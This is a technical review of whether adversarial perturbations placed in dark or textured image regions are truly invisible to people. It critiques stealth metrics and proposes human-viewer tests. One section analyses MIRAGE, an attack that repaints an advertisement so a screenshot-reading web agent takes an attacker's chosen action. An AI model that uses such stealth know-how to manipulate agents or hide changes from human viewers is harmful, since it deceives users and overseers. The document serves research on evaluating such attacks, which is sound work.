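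Ordinary screens span part of this transition. DICOM's *The Grayscale Standard Display Function*, a standard for medical displays, defines a just noticeable difference (JND) at each luminance for a small striped square. *Grayscale Resolution* (2020), by the display maker JVC, lists two of these JNDs, 0.024 cd/m² on a background of 1 cd/m² (2.4%) and 3.3 cd/m² on a background of 500 cd/m² (0.67%). People therefore need a larger percentage change on the darker background, but far less added light.

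### An equal code step is not an equal step in light

Most ordinary image files follow the sRGB standard, which spaces code values to follow perceived lightness, at least roughly. If equal code steps were equal steps in light, the dark steps would show as bands and many of the bright ones would be too small to see. For code values *v* above 10, the light from a grey pixel, as a fraction of white, is

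$$Y = \left(\frac{v/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976, converts this light into a lightness *L\** between 0 (black) and 100 (white):

$$L^* = \begin{cases} 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16 & \text{if } Y > 0.0089 \\ 903.3\,Y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under a budget of 8/255, two neighbouring pixels that start out equal can end up at most 16 code values apart. Raising a grey pixel by 16, from 20 to 36, increases its *Y* from 0.0070 to 0.0176 and its lightness from 6.3 to 14.2, a step of 7.9. The table gives the same calculation for a mid-grey and a light grey.

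| Code values | Light, as a share of white | Light multiplied by | Lightness | Lightness step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 36 | 0.70% to 1.76% | 2.52 | 6.3 to 14.2 | 7.9 |
| 128 to 144 | 21.6% to 27.9% | 1.29 | 53.6 to 59.8 | 6.2 |
| 220 to 236 | 71.6% to 83.9% | 1.17 | 87.8 to 93.4 | 5.6 |

The dark step adds about a twelfth as much light as the bright one, but it multiplies the light by 2.5. It is therefore the largest of the three steps in lightness, and under Weber's law it is also the easiest to see. These figures are for greys, where all three colour channels change together.

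### Stray light on the screen

The calculation so far assumes that a black pixel sends no light to the viewer. In a lit room, reflections on the screen add about the same amount of light to every pixel. If this stray light is a fraction *r* of white, the light from a pixel relative to the new white becomes

$$Y' = \frac{Y + r}{1 + r}$$

With stray light equal to 1% of white, the same three increases look like this:

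| Code values | Light, as a share of the original white | Light multiplied by | Lightness | Lightness step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 36 | 1.70% to 2.76% | 1.63 | 13.7 to 19.0 | 5.2 |
| 128 to 144 | 22.6% to 28.9% | 1.28 | 54.4 to 60.4 | 6.0 |
| 220 to 236 | 72.6% to 84.9% | 1.17 | 87.9 to 93.5 | 5.6 |

The dark step has gone from the largest to the smallest, while the other two have barely changed. The steps from 20 and 128 are equal when stray light is a little under 0.6% of white.

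This reversal depends on the choice of formula. Even with the stray light, the dark step increases the light by the largest ratio, so Weber's law would still rank it as the most visible. CIELAB also describes how light a surface looks, whereas the DICOM curve is closer to measuring which changes people can only just detect. On a display whose white is 250 cd/m², the curve puts the steps from 20, 128 and 220 at about 55, 32 and 23 JNDs without stray light, and about 36, 31 and 22 with 1% stray light. The dark step is still the largest at 1%, but it drops below the mid-grey step before stray light reaches 2% of white.

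The DICOM figures probably overstate how visible dark changes are in photographs. DICOM assumes that the background is as bright as the stripes on average, so a viewer looking at dark stripes has adapted to the dark. Someone looking at a photograph of a shadow under a bright sky has adapted to a brighter scene, and some of the sky's light scatters inside their eye. Daly (2018), in slides for Dolby Laboratories, lists reflections, adaptation and glare from the surroundings as effects of room light. The calculations here cover only the reflections.

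### Chou and Li's curve

A widely used model from image compression gives a very different answer. Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*, wanted to know how much error a compressed picture could contain before people noticed. Part of their model is a luminance-adaptation curve, which estimates the smallest visible change from the brightness around a pixel:

$$T(B) = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{B/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } B \le 127 \\ \frac{3}{128}(B - 127) + 3 & \text{if } B > 127 \end{cases}$$

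*B* is the local brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale it is closer to luma, a weighted sum of the stored code values, although papers usually call it luminance. The smallest visible change, *T*, is 20 code values at black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 at white.

Papers differ on whether the dark half of the formula includes the "+ 3". *GreedyFool* (2020), which presents an attack, includes it. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) and *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) leave it out. Without it, *T* is 17 at black, falls almost to zero just below mid-grey and then jumps to 3. At a brightness of 120, *T* is 3.5 code values with the "+ 3" and 0.5 without it. People's sensitivity is unlikely to change so abruptly at mid-grey, so the missing 3 is probably a misprint.

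Papers also measure *B* differently. Wu and colleagues use the average brightness of the area around the pixel, whereas *GreedyFool* uses the brightest of the pixel and its eight neighbours. If one of those nine pixels is white and the rest are black, the average gives a threshold of about 12 code values and the maximum gives 6. A paper that only cites a "JND model" doesn't specify which measure it uses.

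Wu and colleagues illustrate the dark end of the curve with a black patch whose centre is slightly brighter. Viewers couldn't see an increase of 5 code values and could hardly see 15 even when they stared, but most of them saw 30 easily. These results fit a threshold of about 20. The viewing conditions followed an international standard for judging television pictures, and viewers sat four image heights from the screen. For a picture 30 cm tall, that is 1.2 metres, about twice as far as many people sit from a desktop monitor. The formula has no terms for viewing distance, screen brightness or stray light.

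### Why the models disagree

At a brightness of 20, Chou and Li's threshold is about 13 code values, so an increase of 16 is only just visible. At 128 the threshold is 3, and the same increase is more than five times the threshold. The table compares the models for this increase. Only the order within each row matters, because the rows use different units.

| Model | From 20 | From 128 | From 220 |
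|---|---|---|---|
| CIELAB lightness, no stray light | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| CIELAB lightness, 1% stray light | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| DICOM JNDs, no stray light | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| DICOM JNDs, 1% stray light | 36 | 31 | 22 |
| Multiples of Chou and Li's threshold | 1.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

The disagreement is mostly about dark tones. On an sRGB display, Chou and Li's thresholds of 3 code values at mid-grey and 6 near white both correspond to a change in light of about 5%, so the bright half of their curve agrees well with Weber's law. At black, their threshold of 20 code values adds only 0.70% of white. For that to be 5% of the background, stray light would have to be about 14% of white, far more than a well-placed monitor normally reflects.

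Older monitors may explain much of this gap. If a monitor's light follows a plain power law with an exponent of 2.4, without sRGB's adjustment near black, code value 20 emits only 0.22% of white. Stray light of about 4% would then be enough to explain the threshold at black. Sund (2022) notes in *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* that the first medical imaging displays were dim and reflected a lot of light. Glare inside the eye and the eye's reduced sensitivity in dim light would raise the threshold further. Chou and Li's curve may therefore reflect the screens of its time as well as the limits of the eye.

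The models also have different purposes. CIELAB is for comparing the lightness of surfaces, including differences that are easy to see. DICOM's JNDs apply to a coarse striped pattern that people see especially well. Chou and Li's thresholds are for compression errors spread through ordinary pictures, and these errors are harder to see than clean stripes. This helps explain why their thresholds are higher, though it doesn't by itself explain why the gap is so wide for dark pixels.

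### Modern screens and dark rooms

Sund tested visibility directly on a modern medical display. He used three settings: black at 1 cd/m² and white at 250 in a dark room, then black at 6 and white at 500, and black at 12 and white at 750, both with the lights on. Ten observers had to say whether faint stripes on dark, mid-grey and bright backgrounds were horizontal or vertical. He defined the threshold as the contrast at which they were right 75% of the time.

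Stripes that repeated every eight pixels became visible at about 0.5 JNDs, with no systematic differences between the three settings on any background. DICOM's curve therefore seems to hold for coarse patterns in the dark. Stripes that repeated every two pixels needed almost ten times as much contrast and were hardest to see on the dark background at the dimmest setting. This supports the idea that darkness can hide pixel-scale noise, but gives much less reason to think that it hides a smudge or a broad patch.

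Fine noise can also be visible in dark areas if it is strong enough. At the dimmest setting, Sund's dark background emitted roughly 1.8 cd/m², about the same as a code value of 20 on an sRGB screen with a white of 250 cd/m². On that screen, pixels alternating between 20 and 36 differ by about 55 JNDs. The average threshold for the fine stripes was around 5 JNDs, so people in a dark room would probably still see the alternation at Sund's viewing distance of 39 cm.

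Sund assumed that each lux of room light falling on the screen adds 0.005 cd/m², which lets us estimate when stray light matters. His brightest room had 110 lux at the screen, which added 0.55 cd/m², or less than 0.1% of the 750 cd/m² white. On a screen with a white of 250 cd/m², stray light would reach 1% of white at about 500 lux, which is typical of a brightly lit office. If a phone with the same reflectance and a white of 1,000 cd/m² were used outdoors under 20,000 lux, stray light would be 10% of white, and the CIELAB steps from 20 and 128 would be 1.7 and 4.8. Reflections would then hide a change to dark pixels that is easy to see in a dark room.

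The screen can also leak light. Some of an LCD's backlight shows through black pixels, which has the same effect as stray light. OLED pixels switch off completely. *What is HDR?* (Chen, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) describes high-dynamic-range (HDR) displays as having "brighter whites and darker blacks". Both technologies tend to remove this extra light, which helps to hide dark changes. A dark perturbation that viewers miss on an old office monitor may still be visible on a new phone at night.

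### Texture hides changes in bright areas too

Contrast masking can also occur on a bright screen. In *Contrast masking in human vision*, Legge and Foley (1980) kept the average luminance of their screen at 200 cd/m², about as bright as white on many monitors. Three practised observers saw two brief flashes of a striped pattern, the masker, and had to say which flash also contained a second, fainter set of stripes. Without a masker, they could detect stripes at about 0.3% contrast.

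Once the masker was strong, the contrast that observers needed grew with roughly the 0.6 power of the masker's contrast:

$$C_{\text{threshold}} \propto C_{\text{masker}}^{0.62}$$

Doubling the masker's contrast raised the threshold for seeing the added stripes by about 54%, and increasing the contrast from 3.2% to 51.2% made the threshold about 5.6 times as high. Very faint maskers made the stripes easier to see, so a nearly plain wall with a trace of texture may not hide a perturbation at all.

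Masking was strongest when the masker and the added stripes were equally fine. A masker half as fine needed about six times as much contrast to hide the stripes equally well, and one twice as fine needed about three times as much. Large, soft folds in a curtain may therefore do little to hide pixel-scale noise, despite their high contrast.

Regular patterns also hide changes less well than irregular ones. Wu and colleagues compare bold diagonal bars with random noise of lower contrast, and argue that the noise hides changes better because the visual system can predict the bars. A formula that measures only contrast would wrongly rank the bars as better at hiding changes.

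Dark and bright areas can each be smooth or busy. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) changed ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount in two places. By their own inspection, the changes were hard to find on a cluttered desk but noticeable on a smooth black bag. One photograph can't establish a general rule, but darkness alone didn't hide the change on the bag.

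Models differ on how to combine the effects of darkness and texture when an area has both. Suppose darkness alone would hide a change of up to 13.3 code values, and texture alone would hide a change of up to 4.6. According to Wu and colleagues, Chou and Li use the larger threshold, 13.3. A later model adds the two thresholds and subtracts a quarter of the smaller one, which gives about 16.7. An increase of 16 code values would therefore be visible under Chou and Li's rule but not under the later one.

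## Have attacks confined to dark or textured regions been shown to be stealthier?

MIRAGE, Dai and colleagues' attack on AI agents that operate websites, uses a dark-pixel mask that lowers its LPIPS and TV scores. The mask also reduces the number of pixels the attack may alter, so the lower scores don't show that darkness hides the changes. The evidence for textured regions is somewhat better, but most of it also comes from metrics rather than human viewers.

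### What the mask restricts

The attack alters one region of a web page, such as an advertisement, so that an agent reading a screenshot of the page takes an action the attacker chose. The region measures about 300 by 300 pixels.

MIRAGE repaints this whole region with an image generator, staying close to the original picture, and adds a pixel perturbation to it with a budget of 16/255. The mask limits only the perturbation to the darkest 30% of pixels. The repainting can change bright pixels too, so MIRAGE as a whole is not confined to dark ones.

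The table compares three versions of the attack.

| Version | Attack success | LPIPS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting, plus changes to the darkest 30% | 95.7% | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| Repainting, plus changes to the whole region | 97.4% | 0.106 | 0.043 |
| Changes to the darkest 30%, no repainting | 73.6% | 0.060 | 0.038 |

With repainting, the mask lowered LPIPS by 36% and TV by 14%, which Dai and colleagues call a significant improvement in visual stealth. It also lowered attack success by 1.7 percentage points, or about three of the 163 test tasks.

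### Darker pixels or fewer pixels?

Without the mask, the attack could alter more than three times as many pixels, each by just as much. Altering fewer pixels would normally lower LPIPS and TV, regardless of where in the image they were.

The paper doesn't report running the same attack on a random 30% of pixels or on the brightest 30%, tests that could have separated the two explanations. If the random mask had also given an LPIPS of about 0.068, darkness would have contributed nothing to the drop.

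Results from the version without repainting even suggest that changing dark pixels may raise LPIPS more than changing other pixels. Changes to the darkest 30% scored 0.060 on their own. If they contributed about as much in the full attack, then allowing changes to the other 70% added only 0.038. Each dark pixel would then account for nearly four times as much LPIPS as each of the others. This estimate is rough, because LPIPS contributions don't simply add up and the attack may have made stronger pixel changes when used without repainting.

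Even a random mask would only show how LPIPS responds to dark pixels, not whether people see changes there.

### "Darkest" does not mean dark

The mask selects the darkest 30% of the region's pixels, however bright they are. If the region is a white panel with black text covering 10% of its pixels, the other 20% must come from the white background. On a pale grey panel with no text, every selected pixel is pale. According to Chou and Li's curve, a change at a brightness of 235 becomes visible at about 5.5 code values, well within the budget of 16, whereas a change at a brightness of 20 must reach about 13.

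In one failure shown by Dai and colleagues, their attack left a conspicuous patch on a simple, light-coloured background. They describe the screenshot as "visually aggressive". They report that the mask helps most when the original image is dark, and recommend regions that are both dark and complex. But because the background in the failed example was both light and simple, we can't tell from it whether darkness or texture would have hidden the attack.

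The formula for choosing pixels is also a poor guide to how dark they look. The paper calls it relative luminance, but it is luma:

$$0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

The brightest pure blue a screen can show has a luma of 29, the same as a very dark grey, but on an sRGB display the blue emits nearly six times as much light. The two formulas rank greys in the same order, so the error mainly affects strong colours, which are common in advertisements.

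As printed, the algorithm selects the pixels once, before the generator repaints the region, so some of them may no longer be among the darkest in the finished image.

### What does a score of 0.068 cover?

Dai and colleagues don't name the LPIPS backbone or say whether they measured the altered region or the whole screenshot. If they averaged over a 1280 by 720 pixel screenshot, the altered region would cover 9.8% of it and have a score of about 0.70.

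*IAP* allows a check on this arithmetic. For a round patch covering 11% of a photograph, it reports an LPIPS of 0.085 locally and 0.016 over the whole image. The whole-image score is higher than the 0.009 or so that area alone would predict, because features just outside the patch change too. The same correction would lower the estimated local score for MIRAGE from 0.70 to about 0.4. MIRAGE's region is larger, so the correction should be smaller, and the local score would probably lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

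For comparison, these are the local scores that *IAP* reports for five patch attacks on ImageNet photographs. Each range covers four target classifiers.

| Attack | Type of patch | Local LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | Openly visible | 0.78–0.79 |
| Google Patch | Openly visible | 0.74–0.77 |
| GDPA | Blended into the photograph | 0.54–0.61 |
| MPGD | Changes of at most 16/255 | 0.19–0.32 |
| IAP | Designed to be invisible | 0.06–0.23 |

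If 0.068 is a local score, MIRAGE is close to the best results in the table. If it is an average over the screenshot, MIRAGE's region scores higher than the MPGD patches, which viewers picked out 94.5% of the time. These interpretations support opposite conclusions about stealth, although the comparison is approximate because the two papers may have used different backbones.

The paper attributes MIRAGE's low LPIPS partly to the small area that the attack alters. This suggests that the score was averaged over the whole screenshot, since altering a small area would not lower a score measured only inside the region.

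The TV scores are just as hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the clean page's TV for comparison.

### The viewer study

Thirty people each saw ten pairs of screenshots and picked the one in each pair that looked malicious. MIRAGE had altered one screenshot in the pair, and another attack had altered the other. Each of the five other attacks appeared in two pairs, so each was compared with MIRAGE 60 times. The paper reports LPIPS and TV for three of those five attacks.

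| Rival | What it adds | LPIPS | TV | Votes for rival | Votes for MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Attack | Text in the same region | not given | not given | 54 | 6 |
| Context Ignoring | Text in the same region | not given | not given | 59 | 1 |
| Popup Attack | A pop-up | 0.093 | 0.041 | 52 | 8 |
| EIA | Text on the page | 0.209 | 0.035 | 58 | 2 |
| WebInject | Noise over the whole screen | 0.275 | 0.066 | 55 | 5 |

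The paper's text says people flagged MIRAGE only 8 times across all trials, but 8 is the count for the pop-up comparison alone. The votes against MIRAGE in the paper's table add up to 22 of 300, or 7%.

People never compared MIRAGE with a clean page, so neither figure is a detection rate. Someone who noticed an odd patch in one screenshot and a pasted instruction in the other would probably pick the instruction as more malicious. MIRAGE could therefore be rated less malicious in nearly every comparison even if everyone saw its patch. The study does suggest that MIRAGE looks less malicious than pasted text, a pop-up or noise over the entire screen.

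The study also can't show whether the mask helped, because Dai and colleagues showed people only other attacks, not the version that changes the whole region. The ten pairs are a small sample of pages too, and the result could depend on how many of them had dark, busy images in the altered region.

EIA had the lowest total variation of the four attacks, which doesn't match the votes against it. LPIPS matched the votes better, since MIRAGE had both the lowest LPIPS and the fewest votes against it in every comparison, but four attacks are too few to establish how well LPIPS predicts suspicion.

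### Weighting changes by texture

Luo and colleagues proposed placing changes where the picture already varies. They calculate the standard deviation (SD) of each pixel and its eight neighbours, then divide the size of the change by it. The distance between the two images is the sum over all pixels:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\mathrm{SD}_i}$$

Here δ is the change to pixel *i*. A change of 8 code values counts as 8 where the SD is 1, but only 0.4 where it is 20. Their attack prioritises pixels where a change helps fool the classifier and adds little to this distance.

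On small colour photographs, their attack averaged a distance of 52, compared with 92 for the worst of three rivals. This is weak evidence of stealth, because the attack was designed to keep that distance low. They judged appearance by looking at example images themselves. The images were only 28 or 32 pixels wide, so the results may not carry over to a full-size photograph or web page.

A more basic problem is that the formula overestimates how well edges hide changes. At the straight edge of a black letter on white paper, a pixel's neighbourhood might contain three black pixels and six white ones. Its SD is about 120 code values, so the formula rates the edge as better at hiding changes than gravel, even though people can easily see a ragged edge on a letter.

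*IAP* reduces this problem by measuring horizontal and vertical variation separately and using the smaller value. A vertical edge doesn't vary from top to bottom, so the formula no longer counts it as texture. A diagonal edge varies in both directions, so the formula can still count it as texture.

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022) tested texture weighting more fairly in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*. At a fixed strength, weighting made attacks fool the classifier less often, so they adjusted the strength until the weighted and unweighted attacks succeeded equally often. The table shows their results for the one-step attack FGSM against the ResNet-50 classifier on 1,000 photographs.

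| Attack success | LPIPS, unweighted | LPIPS, weighted | L2, unweighted | L2, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Weighting cut LPIPS by roughly half, even though the perturbations were larger by the L2 norm. A lower attack success rate can't explain the drop in this comparison. The result is more credible for texture than it would be for darkness, because Hammou and colleagues found that LPIPS captures contrast masking well.

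However, these perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.55 in a photograph of this size means a typical change of about 0.27 code values, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. People would almost certainly not notice either version, so halving the LPIPS score may have made no difference to what they see. The test therefore doesn't show that texture can hide a change that would otherwise be visible.

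The benefit of weighting also varied between attacks and images. When weighting was added to an attack that already minimises the L2 norm, LPIPS stayed at 0.0033 for one classifier. Karli and colleagues give pictures of a flag and an umbrella as examples where weighting was ineffective, perhaps because such pictures have large plain areas.

### Choosing where to put a patch

Location matters more when an attack is limited to one patch. *IAP* looks for a place that is both textured and important to the classifier. It divides each pixel's importance by an estimate of how sensitive people are to changes there, adds up the results within each possible patch position, and picks the position with the highest total.

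The attack then adjusts the patch in steps. As printed, the update rule makes larger changes in textured areas and multiplies each change by the pixel's current value. If it raises a code value of 200 by 20, it would, all else equal, raise a value of 20 by only 2 and leave a value of 0 unchanged. MIRAGE's mask does the reverse, limiting the pixel perturbation to the darkest pixels. The update rule fits Weber's law better because it changes dark and bright pixels by about the same percentage.

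Of the methods compared here, the attack in *IAP* has the strongest result with human viewers, who picked out its patches 4.2% of the time in direct comparison with clean images. But the study tested the whole method against MPGD, which differs in more than placement, so its results don't show how much placement contributed.

The paper credits most of the invisibility to the rule for adjusting the patch. When the team replaced that rule with a standard optimiser, the similarity scores became much worse. The rule combines texture, brightness and a restriction on colour changes, and the comparison doesn't test them separately. The viewers' judgements therefore support the combination, but not texture placement alone.

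### Hiding changes in colour

Zhao and colleagues shift perturbations towards colours where people are less likely to notice a difference. This matters most for attacks that must fool the classifier by a wide margin, because these need larger perturbations. In one such test, a standard attack and their version both succeeded on every image, but the total colour difference was 242 for the standard attack and 136 for theirs.

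Their attack minimises this same figure, and they offer only example pictures as evidence of how the perturbations look. They acknowledge that the advantage may be slight when the perturbation is small.

They also say that neither their method nor ordinary perturbations work well in smooth areas with weak colour, such as overcast skies and white web pages, which also have little texture to hide a change. To improve results elsewhere in the picture, they combined colour distance with texture weighting, which moved changes out of smooth areas and into busy ones. They show the effect on one photograph and leave a fuller study to later work.

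### Spreading changes out

A mask forces an attack to use fewer pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested a rule that forces an attack to use more. They studied attacks that limit the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all code values. With a limit of 400, such an attack could change two code values by 200 each or 50 by 8 each.

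The team capped the change to any single value and reran each attack within that limit. For each attack, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of its original success rate. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50 attacks on ImageNet, using the median LPIPS over successful images.

| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | LPIPS, uncapped | LPIPS, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
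| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.4% | 85.5% | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% | 83.7% | 0.0098 | 0.0073 |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 90.1% | 88.6% | 0.0041 | 0.0025 |

The caps cut LPIPS by 26% to 68% and lowered attack success by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. LPIPS also fell when the team compared only photographs on which both versions had succeeded, so easier images don't explain the drop.

A capped attack might score lower simply because it changes the image less in total. To test whether the cap really spreads changes out, Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with almost exactly the same L1 norm. For APGD-L1, the median largest change fell from about 117 code values to 4. They also estimated how many values carried most of the change:

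$$S = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

If 50 values change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, *S* is 50. The median *S* rose from 215 to 1,770 under the cap, so the cap spread the same total change over more values. The LPIPS comparison in the table is a separate test, in which the attacks had the same maximum total change but didn't necessarily use all of it.

Shirian and colleagues had no viewers judge the images, and they say that lower LPIPS doesn't establish that people can't see the changes. Their result also concerns how many values change, not where. An attack could stay within the cap and still place all its changes around a cat's eyes, where Sen's participants noticed them more easily.

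The result still gives a reason to doubt the usual explanation that darkness lowered MIRAGE's LPIPS score. For the same total change, a dark-pixel mask would force larger changes into fewer pixels, which these tests suggest would raise LPIPS. But MIRAGE kept the same cap of 16/255 with and without the mask, so the mask also reduced the total change the attack could make. That reduction alone may explain the lower score.

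## How should a claim of stealth be tested?

Researchers can test a claim that a perturbation is imperceptible only if it specifies an observer, a task and viewing conditions. "Invisible at 8/255" specifies none of these. A testable version might be that people with normal colour vision pick out the perturbed photograph at most 55% of the time when they compare it with the clean one for up to ten seconds on a desktop monitor 60 cm away. Guessing would score 50%, so this limit allows people to see the change in about 10% of trials and guess in the rest. Researchers should set the limit before collecting any answers so that they can't choose one to fit their results.

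The viewing conditions should also suit the claim. Changes to dark pixels are easiest to see on a bright screen in a dark room, so testing them in a sunlit office would be too lenient.

### Reporting the scores

A reviewer can ask for the following without requiring any new experiment.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| LPIPS backbone, version of the fitted weights and input scaling | Each can change the score for the same pair of images |
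| Resolution at which LPIPS was computed | Shrinking an image can erase a fine perturbation |
| LPIPS for the whole image and for a tight crop around the change | Unchanged areas lower the average |
| TV formula, units, and whether it is a sum or an average | The choice can reverse a ranking |
| TV of the clean image, the changed image and the perturbation | The changed image's TV mostly reflects what the picture shows |
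| Median, 95th percentile and worst image, as well as the mean | A few conspicuous images can hide in a low average |
| Every metric used to design or tune the attack | A low score on such a metric may only show that the tuning worked |

The mean LPIPS isn't enough because it doesn't show how much scores vary between images. Suppose an attack on 100 photographs produces an LPIPS of 0.01 for 90 of them and 0.41 for the other ten. The mean is 0.05, the same as if all 100 had scored 0.05. An attacker who must use every image will probably be caught because of the worst ten, while one who can choose will use the other 90. Papers should show their worst-scoring images next to typical ones.

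Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, illustrate the last row of the table. They blend ten existing attacks, using weights tuned to fool the classifier while keeping SSIM high, and then report SSIM as a measure of imperceptibility. Against one robust classifier, their images scored 94.43 out of 100, compared with 83.18 for a rival attack. They also report LPIPS and FID, which are better evidence because the tuning didn't use them.

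### Comparing attacks fairly

Attacks should be compared on the same images and at the same success rate, because a weak attack can look stealthy even though it rarely fools the classifier. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, using attacks built on one classifier and tested on several. At a budget of 16/255, the PGD attack had a lower LPIPS than the OPS attack (0.155 against 0.293), which suggests subtler changes, but it succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 96% for OPS.

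A test of stealth should run each attack at many budgets, plot its success rate against its LPIPS, and compare the curves at the same success rate. To succeed about half the time, one attack needed a budget of 22/255 and another only 6/255. At PGD's success rate of 32%, the stronger attacks scored better than PGD because they needed much smaller budgets to reach it.

A paper that compares attacks at the same success rate should define that rate. The rates here are averages over eight classifiers, including the one used to build the perturbations, so two attacks with the same average may differ on the classifier a reader cares about. The average also doesn't show which images each attack succeeded on. A paper should therefore compare scores on the images where both attacks succeeded, as the study of concentrated perturbations did, and report the failures separately.

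Attacks being compared should also change areas of equal size, because scores averaged over the whole screen favour an attack confined to an advertisement. The simplest solution is to confine both attacks to the advertisement. If one of them can't work that way, researchers can still compare how often people notice each attack.

### Controls for a dark-pixel claim

*MIRAGE* compared its dark-pixel mask only with changes to the whole region, which can't separate the effect of choosing dark pixels from the effect of changing fewer pixels. A better experiment would use several masks, each covering 30% of the region.

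| Mask | What comparing it with the dark mask tests |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | Whether dark pixels hide changes better than an arbitrary selection |
| The dark mask taken from another image | Whether the mask's shape explains the result |
| Brightest pixels | Whether brightness makes a difference |
| Most textured pixels | Whether texture hides changes better than darkness |

The borrowed mask is necessary because dark pixels tend to cluster, in shadows or letters, while random pixels are scattered. Scattering raises a perturbation's TV even if the number of pixels and the size of each change stay the same. A dark mask could therefore have a lower TV than a random one because of its shape alone.

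Darkness and texture often occur together, so the experiment should also separate them. It could compare four equal sets of pixels: dark and smooth, dark and textured, bright and smooth, and bright and textured. If changes are equally hard to see in both textured sets and easy to see in both smooth ones, then texture, rather than darkness, is hiding them.

Each comparison is worth running twice, once with the same budget for every mask and once with budgets adjusted until the attacks succeed equally often. Suppose the dark mask needs a budget of 24/255 to match the success rate of a random mask at 16/255. Changes to the dark pixels can then be up to 50% larger, so the mask may not make the attack less visible overall.

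An attack may also produce a different pattern for each mask. Adding the same kind of random noise inside every mask would remove that difference and test the effect of location. People then have to judge how visible the noise is, because LPIPS alone can't determine that.

### What a panel of metrics adds

Dai, Zhang and colleagues report nine scores for each attack. They argue that metrics can disagree about adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against any one of them, so no single metric should decide whether an attack is stealthy. Their nine scores fall into three groups:

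- **Six full-reference metrics** are PSNR, LPIPS, DISTS, a version of SSIM that works at several scales (MS-SSIM), a neural-network score called TOPIQ-FR, and LF, the average difference between coarse versions of the two images.
- **Two no-reference metrics**, NIQE and CLIP-IQA, rate the changed image alone, as a person who has never seen the original would have to.
- **FID** compares the whole set of changed images with the clean set, using features from an Inception network.

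The panel is useful because these scores can conflict. The table shows four of the attacks at 16/255, and lower is better for all three metrics.

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96% | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

OPS has the best NIQE score of these attacks and the worst FID score. A paper that reported only NIQE could call OPS the stealthiest, but a reviewer would have good reason to object based on the other columns.

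But the nine scores are not all independent. Several, including LPIPS, DISTS and FID, rely on features from neural networks, which adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb. FID ranks the seven standard attacks in the paper's main comparison in exactly the order of their success rates. This may be because stronger attacks are easier to see, but FID may also be measuring how badly they disrupt a network. An Inception classifier, the type of network FID uses, was among the models the attacks were tested on.

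Dai, Zhang and colleagues also used the panel to tune the method it was meant to evaluate. Their method adds a penalty to existing attacks that discourages them from pushing many pixels to the limit of the budget. They chose the strength of this penalty for each attack to get the best stealth scores on the same 1,000 images used for the final results. Testing the chosen settings on new images would remove the advantage of tuning on the test images.

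FID adds a practical problem, because it is unreliable for small sets of images. Nafi and colleagues avoided optimising it for that reason.

Low scores, even on many metrics, don't show how often people would notice the change. If all nine scores improve, the change is probably less visible than before, but it may still be easy to see. Dai, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't fully match human perception and say the next step is to run studies with people.

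### Designing the human test

A sound test has two versions, one where viewers see a single image at a time and one where they see the original and perturbed images side by side, because a change can pass one and fail the other. Each version should use different viewers, since comparing the images directly teaches people what the perturbation looks like.

Both versions of the test should include clean images. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), participants judged whether two images were identical or different. Some pairs showed a photograph beside an identical copy, and others showed it beside a perturbed version. The identical pairs show how often people report differences that aren't there. The study also randomised the order of the pairs and which image was on the left, so a habit of favouring one side couldn't be mistaken for detection.

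The instructions shouldn't reveal how many images are perturbed. If viewers know that exactly half are, they will keep choosing images until they reach half, whatever they see. Showing viewers examples beforehand also affects what the test measures. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which 330 people saw examples of perturbations at 8/255 and 1/255 next to unperturbed images before judging 50 images each. This is a reasonable test of prepared observers, but it can't establish what an unsuspecting person would notice.

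*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) suggests that telling viewers about an attack can make a large difference to whether they notice it. It studied an attack that hides one picture inside another, where the hidden picture appears when software shrinks the file. Only 2 of 78 people noticed the attack without being told about it. After being told, people new to such attacks found more of the altered images than people with prior knowledge did, but they also wrongly flagged more clean ones.

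To test whether a perturbed image makes viewers suspicious, researchers can give them an ordinary task, such as finding a price on a web page, and ask afterwards whether anything looked odd. Each person can give only one unprompted answer, because the question raises suspicion. This test therefore needs many more people than one in which each person judges 50 images.

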